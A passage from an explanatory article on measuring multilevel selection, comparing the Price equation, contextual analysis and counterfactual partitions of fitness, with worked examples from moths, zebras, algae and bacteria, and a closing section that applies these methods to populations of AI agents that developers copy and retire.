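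Under the counterfactual partition, the group's contribution also grows gradually with the strength of the group effect, without the jump that Sober and Wilson's definition produces. If groupmates are identical and an individual has fitness w = z + cZ in a group but z alone, the partition assigns a share of c/(1 + c) to groups, which is about a thousandth when c is 0.001. Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, points out that this solution does not require restricting the word "group" to cases with group effects.

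Curved fitness functions don't create a false group effect either. In the optimum example, w − Ω is zero for all four individuals, so the group's contribution is zero in every grouping. Unmeasured traits cannot create a false group effect, because an individual keeps them when it leaves the group. However, this method requires finding out what Ω is.

Shelton and Michod interpret the partition by assuming that only group selection can make cells do worse outside the group, because selection on solitary cells should improve their performance alone. If a cell's allocation to growth would be harmful outside the colony, that is therefore evidence that group selection shaped the trait. The assumption excludes chance changes in gene frequency and genes with side effects on other traits, either of which could lower solitary fitness without group selection.

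The amounts depend on how one scales fitness. Suppose that living in a colony doubles every cell's number of offspring, so that w = 2Ω. Half of Cov(w, z) then counts as the group's contribution, but the mean trait value changes no faster than it would among solitary cells, because dividing by mean fitness cancels the doubling. If w and Ω are each divided by their own mean first, the group's contribution is zero. Shelton and Michod used relative fitnesses in 2014 and absolute ones in 2020, and they call the difference a minor one of notation, but in this example it changes the group's contribution. The relative version seems better for measuring how groups alter evolution.

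### Three kinds of selection

No selection takes place within a colony of identical cells, yet Cov(Ω, z) can be large. Shelton and Michod conclude that "individual selection" can mean either within-group selection or what they call global individual selection, the change that would occur without any group effects. Cov(Ω, z) measures global individual selection, and Cov(w − Ω, z) measures group-specific selection, so there are at least three kinds of selection.

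When groupmates differ, the three quantities overlap, so they can't be added together. For the four moths, global individual selection is the full covariance of 0.5, which already includes the within-group term.

Shelton and Michod suspect that global individual selection and within-group selection cannot act in opposite directions, because a cell that divides faster than its groupmates would also divide faster alone. Aggression may be an exception. An aggressive animal can take food from its groupmates, but without rivals its aggression might only waste energy. Within-group selection would then favour a trait that global individual selection opposes.

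### When the group helps to produce the trait

Counterfactual fitness does not specify how the group affects fitness. A group may protect its members without changing them, or it may change a trait on which their fitness depends. Woodlice, which are small land crustaceans, retain water better when they cluster. Suppose that a woodlouse's survival depends only on how well it retains water. Although each woodlouse retains water partly because of its companions, two that retain water equally well survive equally well in any group. The group therefore has no effect when the trait is held fixed, and β2 is zero if fitness is linear in the trait.

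Bourrat, who gives the example of woodlice, therefore splits the trait instead of fitness:

z = α + γ

Here α is the trait value the individual would have in isolation, which he calls the aggregative component, and γ is the difference that being in the group makes to it, the non-aggregative component. Dividing fitness by its mean gives the relative fitness ω, and the change in the mean trait value is

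Δmean(z) = Cov(ω, α) + Cov(ω, γ)

Bourrat assigns the first part to individuals and the second to the collective. His numerical example has the same traits and fitnesses as the four moths, but now the group has helped to produce the traits:

| Group | Isolation value α | Added by the group γ | Trait z | Relative fitness ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
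| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The mean of ωα is 1.4375. Subtracting the mean of α, 1.25, leaves 0.1875 for individuals. The mean of ωγ is 0.8125, and subtracting 0.75 leaves 0.0625 for the collective. The methods disagree about the same change of 0.25:

| Method | Individual part | Group part |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Price equation | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Contextual analysis | 0.25 | 0 |
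| Bourrat's split of the trait | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

Contextual analysis tests whether the group affects offspring number once the trait is given, and correctly finds that it does not. Bourrat also asks where the trait came from. If all four individuals had the same traits in isolation as in the group, γ would be zero, and he too would assign the whole change to individuals. Traits and offspring numbers alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the group changes the traits, because they are identical in both.

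The split requires a stronger assumption about inheritance than the earlier examples did, namely that offspring resemble their parents in z, including the part that the group added. If offspring dispersed and lived alone, they would presumably lose γ, and the second term of the Price equation, E(wΔz), would no longer be zero.

A split of fitness close to Shelton and Michod's agrees with the split of the trait here, provided that an isolated individual's offspring number equals its isolated trait value. The two disagree when the group affects fitness without changing the trait. In the example of moths protected by dark companions, each member of {2, 3} leaves one extra offspring. If a moth's wing shade would be the same in isolation, γ is zero, and the trait-based split assigns the whole change of 0.3 to individuals. The fitness-based split assigns 0.2 to individuals and 0.1 to the group,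 so it includes the group effect that the trait-based split misses. But if companions also darkened a moth's wings, only the trait-based split would separate that effect from the protection they give.

One could reply that the relevant trait in this example is safety from predators, to which companions do contribute. Bourrat allows traits to include relations to the environment. But the result then depends on which trait the investigator chooses.

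Bourrat prefers to split the trait because causes run from genes to traits and from traits to fitness. He objects that splitting fitness alone hides how individuals change one another's traits. He also mentions that a single equation could split both, which seems the natural choice when an individual's companions affect both its traits and its survival.

### Bourrat's test of independence

Biologists often describe selection at two levels as acting in opposite directions. Bourrat argues that this makes sense only if selection at one level can change while selection at the other stays the same. Complete independence is impossible, because the traits and fitness of a group depend on those of its members. He therefore proposes a test of *weak* independence, which requires that the strength of selection on individuals can change without necessarily changing its strength at the group level, while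 groups still depend on their members in this way. Strength here means the slope of relative fitness on the trait or on the relevant component.

Bourrat changes one individual's trait or its number of offspring and keeps the other fixed. In the examples for contextual analysis and the neighbour approach, fitness is the sum of the individual trait and the group mean.

| Partition | Change to one individual | Strength for individuals | Strength for groups |
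|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Price equation | z from 2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.25, within its group | 0.5 to 1 |
| Contextual analysis | z from 2 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.85 |
| Neighbour approach | z from 2 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.575 | 0.125 to 0.425 |
| Split of fitness | One more offspring | 0.375 to 0.556 | 0.125 to 0.111 |
| Split of the trait | α from 1 to 0 | 0.6 to 0.3 | 1 to 1 |

Only the split of the trait passes Bourrat's test, because changing α does not change γ. Changing one without the other may be impossible in some species, but Bourrat requires only that the change be logically possible.

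The test is less decisive than the table suggests. Bourrat changes both traits and fitnesses when testing the first three partitions, but only traits when testing the trait-based split, which passes. If either member of the second group has one more offspring, the trait-based strength for groups rises from 1 to 1.33. The fitness-based split fails only because the extra offspring raises the population mean by which every fitness is divided. With undivided fitnesses, the slope of w − Ω on z stays at 0.25. Each split therefore passes when the change is to the quantity it splits. Bourrat argues that traits come before fitness in the causal order. That may be a good reason to intervene on traits, but it would support the trait-based split even without the test.

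### What counts as being alone

Both splits need values that nobody can observe while the individual is in its group. In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat describes a favourable case, in which a researcher could separate a swarm of bees, measure each bee's behaviour and put the swarm back together. In other cases, separation would destroy the individuals. Removal also does not always reveal the isolated value, because a trait that developed over a long time in the group may persist afterwards. For example, a cell from a human body would keep most of its characteristics for a while in a culture dish.

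Researchers can instead study free-living relatives, as Michod and his collaborators have done with different species of volvocine algae. But relatives that have long lived alone have probably evolved other differences, so their fitness is only a rough guide to Ω.

If isolation is lethal, Ω is zero for everyone, and so is Cov(Ω, z). All selection then counts as group-specific, whatever the trait. Suppose bees with stronger wings survive better in the colony only because they escape more birds. If every bee would soon die outside the colony, the fitness-based split assigns even this advantage to the group. That seems to overstate group selection, since the colony keeps all the bees alive but does not explain why the stronger ones do better.

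Isolation also changes the environment, and there are many ways to be alone. Bourrat suggests that, if a trait varies between solitary environments, one would have to measure it across the normal range and weight each environment by its probability. Deciding what is normal is partly a practical judgement. The altruism example, where w = 1 − z + 8Z, illustrates how much can depend on it. A non-altruist alone leaves one offspring, but the number for a lone altruist depends on what happens to its help:

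| Fate of a lone altruist's help | Its offspring alone | Cov(Ω, z) | Cov(w − Ω, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is lost | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| It keeps only the quarter it would receive in its group | 2 | +0.25 | 0 |
| It keeps all of it | 8 | +1.75 | −1.5 |

The first row gives the same result as contextual analysis, and the second gives the same result as the neighbour approach. Data from inside the groups cannot show which row to use. For example, a bacterium that secretes siderophores might lose nearly all of them in a large flask but keep most of them in a tiny droplet, and either setting could count as isolation.

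According to Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, biologists have no agreed method for measuring counterfactual fitness. They could shake a culture to stop cells from forming groups, or engineer mutants that cannot form them, but nobody has established how relevant these substitutes are. Both shaking and mutations can also affect cells in other ways.

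The same article disputes a wider use of counterfactual fitness. Shelton and Michod measure progress in the evolution of multicellular organisms by the fall in counterfactual fitness, which can reach zero while the group's fitness is high, and they describe the two as becoming "decoupled". Bourrat and colleagues prove that if the distribution of group sizes is stable, cells and groups have the same long-term growth rate when both are measured over the same events. So when counterfactual fitness falls and group fitness rises, the two are being measured in different environments, and no fitness passes from the cells to the group.

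Bourrat and colleagues give the example of yeast that researchers selected for settling quickly in liquid. Its cells form snowflake-shaped clusters, where elongated cells are favoured because more of them fit into a cluster. Elongated cells would be at a disadvantage alone. Bourrat and colleagues point out that if they also did better alone, the cells in clusters would still evolve in the same way, because selection there acts on how cells perform in clusters.

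This is a problem for the partition as well. Suppose that elongated and round cells are equally common, and that in a cluster elongated cells leave six offspring and round ones five. If elongated cells would leave three offspring alone and round ones four, the partition gives +0.5 for the group and −0.25 for individuals. If they would leave five and four alone, it gives zero for the group and +0.25 for individuals. Elongated cells may owe their success in the cluster to the same packing in both cases, but in the second the group-specific term is zero because an unrelated advantage would have been equally large if the cells were alone.

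## Whether the between-group term overcounts group selection

On the standard reading of the multilevel Price equation, group selection accounts for half of the change among the four moths, although no moth would do better or worse in another group. Heisler and Damuth, Okasha and Bourrat consider this a miscount because they hold that group selection requires a group effect. The between-group term can also undercount group selection, as in the altruism example, where the by-product was negative. Defenders reply that the moths do not form real groups, that the answer depends on how individuals compete, or that group selection means a difference in output between groups.

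### Why group selection might require a group effect

A defender of the Price reading can reject the intuition that there is no group selection among the moths. Okasha finds this implausible because much of biologists' interest in group selection came from its potential to explain altruism. Altruism always involves a group effect, since altruists raise the fitness of those around them, so a definition that allows group selection without a group effect does not fit that purpose. Okasha and Paternotte connect the point to Williams's fleet deer. Where a group benefits only fortuitously, they write, the Price approach "wrongly detects a component of group selection".

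The argument from altruism is not conclusive. It shows that the best-known candidates for group selection have group effects, but Okasha himself notes that most evolutionists also allow group selection of traits that are not altruistic. The way biologists treat correlated traits is a better reason to think that the between-group term overcounts. When weight is correlated with coloration, they hold coloration fixed before they conclude that selection favours weight, and it is hard to see why they should treat a group's mean trait differently.

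### Soft selection

Requiring a group effect has an awkward consequence, because a group effect can exist even if no group does better than any other. In soft selection, every group produces the same number of offspring, for example because each has the same amount of food, and its members compete for shares. Okasha gives an example with fifty animals in five groups of ten. Each group leaves twenty offspring, but large animals leave more of them than small ones do:

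| Group | Large animals | Small animals | Offspring of each large animal | Offspring of each small animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 1.6 |

Let z be 1 for small animals and 0 for large ones. The share of small animals falls from 0.5 to 0.29. All groups are equally fit, so the between-group term is zero, and the Price equation attributes the whole change of −0.21 to selection within groups. Contextual analysis splits the same change into −0.35 for individuals and +0.14 for groups. The group part is positive because an animal of either size tends to leave more offspring when its companions are small.

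Sober and Wilson told Okasha that they see no group selection in this case. According to *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, most researchers who have discussed the problem seem to agree. Goodnight and two colleagues took the opposite view in 1992, because an individual's fitness under soft selection depends on the group it belongs to. The article argues that this dependence is part of the competition between individuals. Making one member larger changes how the group divides its food, but not how many offspring the group leaves.

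Contextual analysis also seems to violate the geneticist Richard Lewontin's principle that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level. In 2004, Okasha answered that the principle certainly holds if a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it founds, but that if group fitness is the average fitness of the members, the principle is what the two sides dispute. On balance he preferred contextual analysis, even for soft selection. In his 2006 book he made an exception for soft selection and favoured the Price approach there, but Bourrat argues that his reasons are flawed.

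Okasha's 2004 answer makes contextual analysis consistent, but the +0.14 is still hard to accept as group selection. Accepting it would mean that group selection favours small animals even though groups of small animals leave no more offspring than groups of large ones. One could require both a group effect and a covariance between group trait and group fitness. Under that rule, neither the moths nor Okasha's fifty animals would be a case of group selection. But the rule determines whether group selection occurs, not how much of the change it causes.

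### Groups defined by interaction

Sober and Wilson keep the between-group term but restrict it to groups whose members affect one another's fitness through the trait in question. On this view the term does not overcount group selection. It does not apply to a herd of zebras in which each animal escapes lions by its own speed, for example, because they would not count such a herd as a group.

Sober and Wilson's definition has the advantage of giving a biological reason for dividing a population into groups one way rather than another. The Price equation and contextual analysis both take the division as given.

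Okasha objects that the measured group selection then jumps as soon as there is even a trivial interaction, and some of Sober's numbers illustrate this. Suppose a fast zebra has a fitness of 0.9 + n/10¹⁰ and a slow one 0.2 + n/10¹⁰, where n is the number of fast zebras in the herd. Suppose also that there are two herds of 100, one with 90 fast zebras and the other with 10. Moving from the slower herd to the faster one would raise a zebra's fitness by about eight billionths.

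The two herds are groups with respect to speed only because of the n/10¹⁰. Without it, all of the selection, a covariance of 0.175, would be individual selection. The herds' mean fitnesses are about 0.83 and 0.27, so when they count as groups, the between-group term is 0.112 and the within-group term is 0.063. On Sober and Wilson's approach, an interaction that no field biologist could detect therefore makes group selection stronger than individual selection. By the contextual coefficient, the group effect contributes only 0.0000000016, about one part in 70 million of the between-group term.

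Sober and Wilson could require interactions to reach some minimum strength, but the jump would then occur at that minimum. Okasha suggests keeping their definition of a group and dropping their measure of group selection. The reason for defining groups by interaction is that interactions affect fitness. Anyone who accepts this reason should measure how much the interactions affect fitness, as contextual analysis tries to do, rather than the whole difference between the groups. Okasha points out that Sober and Wilson call the contextual approach superior in a footnote to their 1998 book, though they consider the difference unimportant for their purposes.

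### The same numbers from different causes

*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* rejects the search for a measure that is right in every case. Suppose that fitness is additive and that all values are deviations from the population mean:

w = c1·z + c2·Z

Here c1 and c2 stand for causal influences, whereas β1 and β2 were the slopes of a fitted regression. One can divide this fitness into an individual part and a group part in two ways:

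| Model | Individual part | Group part |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | c1·z | c2·Z |
| Price approach | c1(z − Z) | (c1 + c2)Z |

Individuals compete across the whole population in the contextual model, but within their own group in the Price model. The individual part of the Price model therefore averages zero in each group. This part determines how members share the group's output, while the group part accounts for all differences in output between groups.

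Both rows add up to the same w, so no table of traits and offspring numbers can show which model is right. The same fitness function can come from quite different processes:

| Fitness | A process that fits the contextual model | A process that fits the Price model |
|---|---|---|
| w = z | Dark moths escape predators wherever they live; the group part is 0 | Two alleles compete for places in an organism's gametes, and organisms differ in output; the group part is Z |
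| w = z − Z | A trait helps its bearer but spreads parasites through the group; the group part is −Z | Larger animals take more of a fixed food supply; the group part is 0 |

For the Price model to be right about the moths, dark companions would have to harm a moth by competing with it and help it by exactly the same amount in some other way. That would be a strange coincidence, and nothing about wings and predators suggests either effect. The whole between-group term is therefore an overcount of group selection among the moths.

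Two such influences do cancel in Okasha's allele example, where genes take the place of individuals and organisms take the place of groups. Organisms with two copies of allele A contribute four gametes, those with one A and one B contribute three, and those with two B's contribute two. In the mixed organisms, A gets into two of the three gametes, an unfair advantage called meiotic drive. Each A allele therefore leaves two copies and each B allele leaves one, whatever organism it is in. With z = 1 for A and 0 for B, each allele's fitness is 1 + z.

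Contextual analysis finds no selection between organisms, since an allele's success does not depend on its partner. Yet organisms with two A's leave twice as many gametes as those with two B's. If a quarter of the organisms have two A's, half have one and a quarter have none, the between-organism and within-organism terms of the Price equation are both 0.125. This seems right, because selection among organisms and drive within them both favour A.

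In 2004, Okasha concluded from similar examples that the Price approach transfers well to genes and organisms, but the contextual approach transfers very badly. He did not count this against contextual analysis, because he thought the analogy between alleles in organisms and organisms in groups was weak. A group's fitness derives from that of its members, whereas an allele's fitness derives from that of the organism. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* gives a simpler explanation. The alleles in an organism compete for a fixed number of gametes, which is the kind of competition the Price model assumes. This explanation seems better, because it also accounts for the moths, where the number of survivors in each group is not fixed.

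### An experiment to decide between the models

If the two models fit the same data, researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. The article proposes blocking the process by which the group mean affects the whole group, while leaving competition within the group intact. Its example is the 2010 study of water striders by Eldakar and colleagues, in which females leave a patch when aggressive males harass them, so all the males there have fewer mates.

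Suppose a male's fitness fits w = z − 3Z (the numbers are invented), where z is his aggression and Z is the average aggression in his patch. In the contextual model, his aggression adds z to his fitness, and the loss of females lowers every male's fitness by 3Z. In the Price model, his advantage over local rivals is z − Z, and the loss of females lowers fitness by 2Z. Now suppose researchers stop females from moving between patches. If the contextual model is right, fitness becomes w = z, and a male's success no longer depends on his rivals' aggression. If the Price model is right, fitness becomes w = z − Z, and he still does worse among aggressive rivals because they compete with him for the same females.

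The article does not claim that such experiments are always feasible, and it warns that a given species may fit neither model. Competition may be partly local and partly population-wide, and fitness may not be additive.

The intervention must also block the entire group effect. In Eldakar and Gallup's later experiment, every pool had five females, but a smaller share of eggs hatched in the aggressive pools. If harassment caused this, keeping females in place would leave part of the group effect intact. A male would then still do worse among aggressive rivals even if the contextual model were right, and researchers could wrongly favour the Price model.

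Comparing the patches' total output would reveal the mistake. If the group effect is fully blocked, the Price model predicts equal output in all patches, and the contextual model predicts *higher* output in aggressive ones. Lower output in aggressive patches would mean that some of the group effect remained.

The proposal is less useful for a trait with no apparent group effect, because researchers need a hypothesis about how the group mean affects the members before they can block the process. There is no candidate process for the moths, which is itself a reason not to call the between-group term group selection.

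### Whether the equation makes a causal claim

Frank denies that the Price equation and contextual analysis are rivals. He argues that the trait z in the general equation is an "abstract placeholder", and that nothing in the mathematics makes it the only cause of fitness. Contextual analysis starts from the same Cov(w, z) and inserts a particular model of fitness, so it extends the Price equation. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, argues more generally that one can always separate a total effect into different component causes, and that the choice reflects the chooser's aims and interests. He describes group selection as one such causal scheme, with advantages and significant limitations.

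If Frank is right, the between-group term cannot overcount anything by itself, and a miscount arises only when someone calls it group selection. This is a fair defence of the equation, and the derivation of the contextual split from Cov(w, z) supports it. But the critics object to the name, which Price, Hamilton and many others gave to the term, and Frank's argument does not show that the name is right.

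Goodnight criticised Gardner's theory of multilevel selection partly because the Price approach can count selection for non-social behaviour as group selection. In *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner replies that this is desirable. If some individuals have better eyesight and, by chance, some groups have more of them than others, part of the selection for good eyesight takes place between groups. Gardner would call that part group selection.

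Gardner argues that just as natural selection is the covariance between trait and fitness across individuals, group selection should be that covariance across groups. Contextual analysis, by contrast, always uses individual fitness and treats the group as part of the individual's surroundings. Gardner concludes that it measures how selection adapts individuals to their groups. This is why it can indicate group selection even when all groups are equally fit.

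Gardner also thinks that critics wrongly expect the between-group term to separate social from non-social traits. Kin selection theory does that, by distinguishing a behaviour's effects on the actor from its effects on relatives. Good eyesight can still be an adaptation of individuals when the between-group term is large, because individual adaptations result from the whole of natural selection, within and between groups. This makes the case of the moths seem somewhat less absurd, since half of the selection can take place between groups even though dark wings evolved because they protect individuals.

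This defence also has a causal side. In his earlier article, Gardner remarks that groups of altruists are fitter because of the altruism itself, not because of a confounding variable. Something similar could be said of fleet deer, since replacing slow deer with fast ones would reduce a herd's losses, so the herd's composition does affect its output. Okasha could accept this and still deny a group effect, because each fast deer saves only itself. The two sides would then agree about what happens to the deer but disagree about whether to call it a group effect.

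### The argument from group adaptation

Gardner's further argument concerns group adaptation rather than terminology. He and Alan Grafen showed in 2009 that selection leads groups to maximize their own fitness only under strict conditions, such as when all members of a group are clones. Gardner therefore takes the between-group term to measure the part of selection that produces group adaptations, and the within-group term to measure the part that undermines them. He adds that good eyesight in a clonal group can be regarded as an adaptation of either the individual or the group. Because their interests coincide, he thinks the question of which one selection has optimized has no empirical content.

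Okasha and Paternotte object that this counts groups as adaptive units even when Williams would have excluded them. Their example is a clonal group of aphids with no social behaviour. Some such groups may do better than others, but most likely only because their members are better adapted as individuals. They accept that how we use the term "group selection" is a matter of choice, but whether the causes of selection operate on individuals or on groups is not.

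They also show that the link with adaptation does not favour the Price approach. Gardner and Grafen's conditions refer to agents that maximize fitness. Okasha and Paternotte consider all possible traits, meaning every way of assigning numbers to the individuals, and not only the traits that happen to vary genetically. They find that groups satisfy the conditions exactly when there are no differences in fitness within any group. One can state this requirement in the terms of either method:

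- In the Price approach, the within-group term is zero for every possible trait.
- In contextual analysis, β1 is zero for every possible trait that varies within groups.

Both statements are equivalent to equal fitness within groups. If groupmates are equally fit, no trait can covary with fitness inside a group, so the within-group term and β1 are both zero. If some groupmates differ in fitness, then fitness itself is a trait with a within-group slope of 1, so both statements fail. A biologist can therefore accept Gardner's view that group selection is whatever produces group adaptation and still not accept the between-group term as its measure.

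### Two meanings of group selection

Part of the disagreement arises because "group selection" refers to two processes. Gardner points out that some of the field studies Goodnight cites define group selection as the proliferation or extinction of groups. Others, including the study of *Impatiens* plants, define it as the effect of an individual's group environment on its fitness. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about whether group selection occurs, how strong it is and in which direction it acts.

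Some philosophers therefore distinguish interaction among members from differences in output between groups, and consider the Price approach appropriate when groups themselves reproduce. If a colony's fitness is the number of colonies it founds, the covariance between colony trait and colony fitness measures which kinds of colony become more common, and it is natural to call this selection among colonies. But that definition of group fitness requires a different equation, and Sober's artefact argument applies to it as well.

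Others doubt that contextual analysis measures group selection either. One could equally describe a nonzero β2 as a sign of selection on individuals whose social environments differ. The *Impatiens* study supports this doubt because it found selection on a plant's neighbourhood even though the plants formed no separate groups that could compete.

Okasha concedes that no argument can be decisive, because either side can define group selection as it likes. But he denies that the issue is only verbal, since some concepts describe the world better than others. Which concept is better may depend on the purpose. Biologists need a measure of group effects to find out whether an individual's group affects its fitness, and the between-group term to find out which groups supply the next generation.

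### Whether, which and how much

In his comments on Okasha's book, Sober distinguishes three questions: whether group selection occurs, whether it is stronger or weaker than individual selection, and how much of the change it causes. In his zebra example, group selection occurs if any effect of the herd on its members is enough, even one of n/10¹⁰. Sober and Wilson's definition of a group correctly implies this. But the between-group term is misleading on the other two questions, because 0.112 exceeds 0.063 although almost all of the difference in fitness comes from the zebras' own speed.

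Sometimes there is no answer to how much of the selection is group selection. Suppose that bacteria with a certain gene secrete and absorb siderophores, and that bacteria without it can do neither. A cell with the gene leaves four offspring in a colony of secretors and two elsewhere. A cell without it leaves two offspring in any colony. The two extra offspring require both the gene and a colony of secretors, so they cannot be divided between the two causes. Some philosophers conclude that selection in such cases does not divide into levels. A regression of offspring number on z and Z would still give two coefficients, but they would change with the mix of colonies in the population, even if each type of cell left the same number of offspring in each type of colony as before.

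## Reading collective-level selection from records of AI agent populations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search. Developers copy agents that get good results, modify others and drop the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about AI models to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Many agents work in teams, so anyone with records of the agents' skills, teams and copies could calculate a between-group term, with skill as the trait and the number of copies as fitness. A positive term would mean that the more skilled teams left more copies per member, but it would not show that any agent did better because of its team.

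Such populations already exist. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCHAMBER*, describe one whose agents all start out identical, built on the same language model, and diverge as each collects notes from its own tasks. The system picks a team of three for every task. At regular intervals it clones agents that dominate one type of task, merges near-duplicates and retires agents whose scores stay low. (Where a system also modifies the copies, that change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, E(wΔz), and not to either covariance.)

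No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied the Price partition or contextual analysis to records of AI agents like these. The general results about by-products still apply to them, because the equation holds for anything that reproduces.

### The nearest published work

In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) writes a multilevel Price equation for firms that employ both people and AI agents. An AI agent's fitness could be how often the firm uses it or how much computing power it receives. Harré chooses the covariance form because it requires no assumptions about causes. But he interprets a positive between-group covariance as group-level selection pressure favouring departments or firms with better collective performance. Suppose a firm uses more accurate AI tools more often, regardless of which department has them. Departments with more accurate tools will then also have more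 heavily used ones, and the covariance will be positive even if the tools in a department never interact.

*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* labels the group term of the Price equation, Cov(W, Z), "group selection". Its simulation has no AI agents, but the results help show when that label is defensible. The simulated consumers harvest a resource with or without restraint. Because this trait has only two values, selection on individuals alone would give the group and individual terms the same sign. When resources were local, the group term for restraint was positive in 96 per cent of the time intervals in the first half of the run, while the individual term was positive in only 12 per cent. Opposite signs are evidence of a group effect here, unless restrained consumers also differed in some other trait. The model does contain group effects,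 since neighbours can share resources and fight over territory.

When all consumers drew on one global resource, the group term was negative in 71 per cent of intervals and the individual term in 78 per cent. This pattern could be a cross-level by-product if restraint reduces a consumer's fitness by the same amount wherever it lives.

Two other studies use the Price equation without splitting selection into levels. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests a companion paper's prediction, derived from the equation, about how far 20 language-model agents will drift from a target when rewards pull them away. Ren and He (2023), in *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, apply a single-level version to 163 weeks of records on 910 Wikipedia articles. They compare 21 ways of dividing the articles into subgroups,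 measuring how much success varies between the subgroups in each. Success can vary this way even if belonging to a subgroup makes no difference to an article.

### Why by-products are likely

Selection among individuals produces a by-product in the between-group term even when groups are formed at random. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users run AI assistants that play games in groups of 4 or 64, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. The players affect one another's payoffs, so there are real group effects. Even without those effects, about 25 per cent of the selection would appear in the between-group term for random groups of four in a population of that size, and about 1.4 per cent for groups of 64.

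The composition of AI agent teams is often far from random. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that most research on multi-agent systems uses copies of a single model. If each team consists of identical copies, the between-group term contains all the selection and β2 is undefined, so nobody can tell from the logs alone whether the teams matter.

Running the same models alone supplies the missing information. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, tested a weak and a strong model, each of them alone and in a team of copies of itself. Suppose that a developer copied agents in proportion to their success rates, which Hwang and colleagues did not do. The strong model's advantage, in percentage points, then divides as follows:

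| Benchmark | Advantage in teams | Advantage alone | Added by the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 23.3 | 30.9 | −7.6 |
| LoCoBench (understanding large programs) | 10.1 | 18.6 | −8.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about documents) | 32.8 | 25.8 | +7.0 |

On the standard reading of the Price equation, the whole first column is group selection. The comparison with solo runs, which is Shelton and Michod's counterfactual partition, suggests that teams reduced the strong model's advantage on two benchmarks and increased it on the third. The last column is uncertain because some of the success rates had standard deviations of about five points over three evaluations. The solo agent also had every tool, while team members had only those for their roles, so the solo runs did not test quite the same agent.

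A score with a ceiling can make β2 nonzero without any team effect. Above a certain skill, the score stops rising, and so does the number of copies if it depends on the score. Fitness is then a curved function of skill. Scores reached such a ceiling in one series of coding tests by Zhang and colleagues, where every method solved all the problems taken from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

Measured skill is also noisy. Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning the same team changed the outcome of about a third of their validation problems. Noise in the individual trait can cause contextual analysis to attribute part of an individual's own effect to the group, especially if teammates are alike. Using the same results both to estimate an agent's skill and to decide how often to copy it adds further error, because a lucky run raises both numbers.

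Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove a result about a similar error. Suppose that researchers regress the gain from teamwork on the score of the single agent. The gain is the team's score minus that same single-agent score, so a lucky solo run raises the baseline and lowers the gain. If λ is the reliability of the solo score and β the true slope, the estimated slope approaches

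λβ − (1 − λ)

If λ = 0.8 and there is no true relationship, the slope is −0.2, so teamwork seems to help weak agents more than strong ones. Yang and Shi avoid this by measuring each model's ability on other types of task. A Price analysis of agents would benefit from the same precaution.

### A score with a ceiling

A hypothetical example shows how a ceiling can mislead both methods. Four agents work in two teams, and each agent's own score determines how many copies the developer makes of it. The number of copies levels off towards 8 as skill increases:

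w = 8 − 8/z

| Team | Skills z | Copies w | Z | W | Cov(w, z) in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The between-group term is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 and the within-group term is 1. Dividing their sum by the mean of 3.5 copies gives a rise in average skill of about 0.61. On the standard reading, slightly more than half of this rise is group selection.

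Contextual analysis reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The slope of copies on skill is 4 in team A and 1 in team B, which is closer to the ceiling. Skill also varies more in team B, so that team dominates the pooled slope, β1, which is 1.6. The slope between the teams is 1.125/0.5625 = 2, so β2 is 2 − 1.6 = +0.4. An agent therefore appears to gain 0.4 copies for each unit of average skill in its team.

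But an agent with skill 2 gets four copies in either team. A regression with a separate constant for each skill level would estimate β2 entirely from this comparison, and the estimate is 0.

A developer who mistakenly credited team B's success to the team itself might copy the whole team, which would give the next generation an average skill of 3. Copying only the best agent would give an average of 4, and no team advantage would be lost, since there was none.

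### When the scoring rule creates the group effect

In this example, each agent gets credit for its own work. Zhang and colleagues instead use the team's result as a shared reward, which updates the competence score of all three members. If the developer in the example likewise gave every agent its team's average number of copies, each member of team A would get two copies and each member of team B would get five.

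The between-group term is still 1.125, but the within-group term falls to zero. The agent with skill 2 now gets more copies in team B, so there is a real group effect on fitness, and β2 is +2. But no agent works better for having a skilled teammate, because the effect comes from how the developer assigns credit. To find out whether teammates improve one another's work, an investigator would need each member's own output as well as the number of copies.

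Copying whole teams has the same consequence. Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues (2024) derive a multilevel Price equation for genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by mutation and selection, in *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad*. In their model, a group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitnesses plus a bonus for being alike. If the bonus is zero, the group is like Williams's herd of fleet deer, except that it reproduces as a unit, so a member of a fitter group still leaves more copies.

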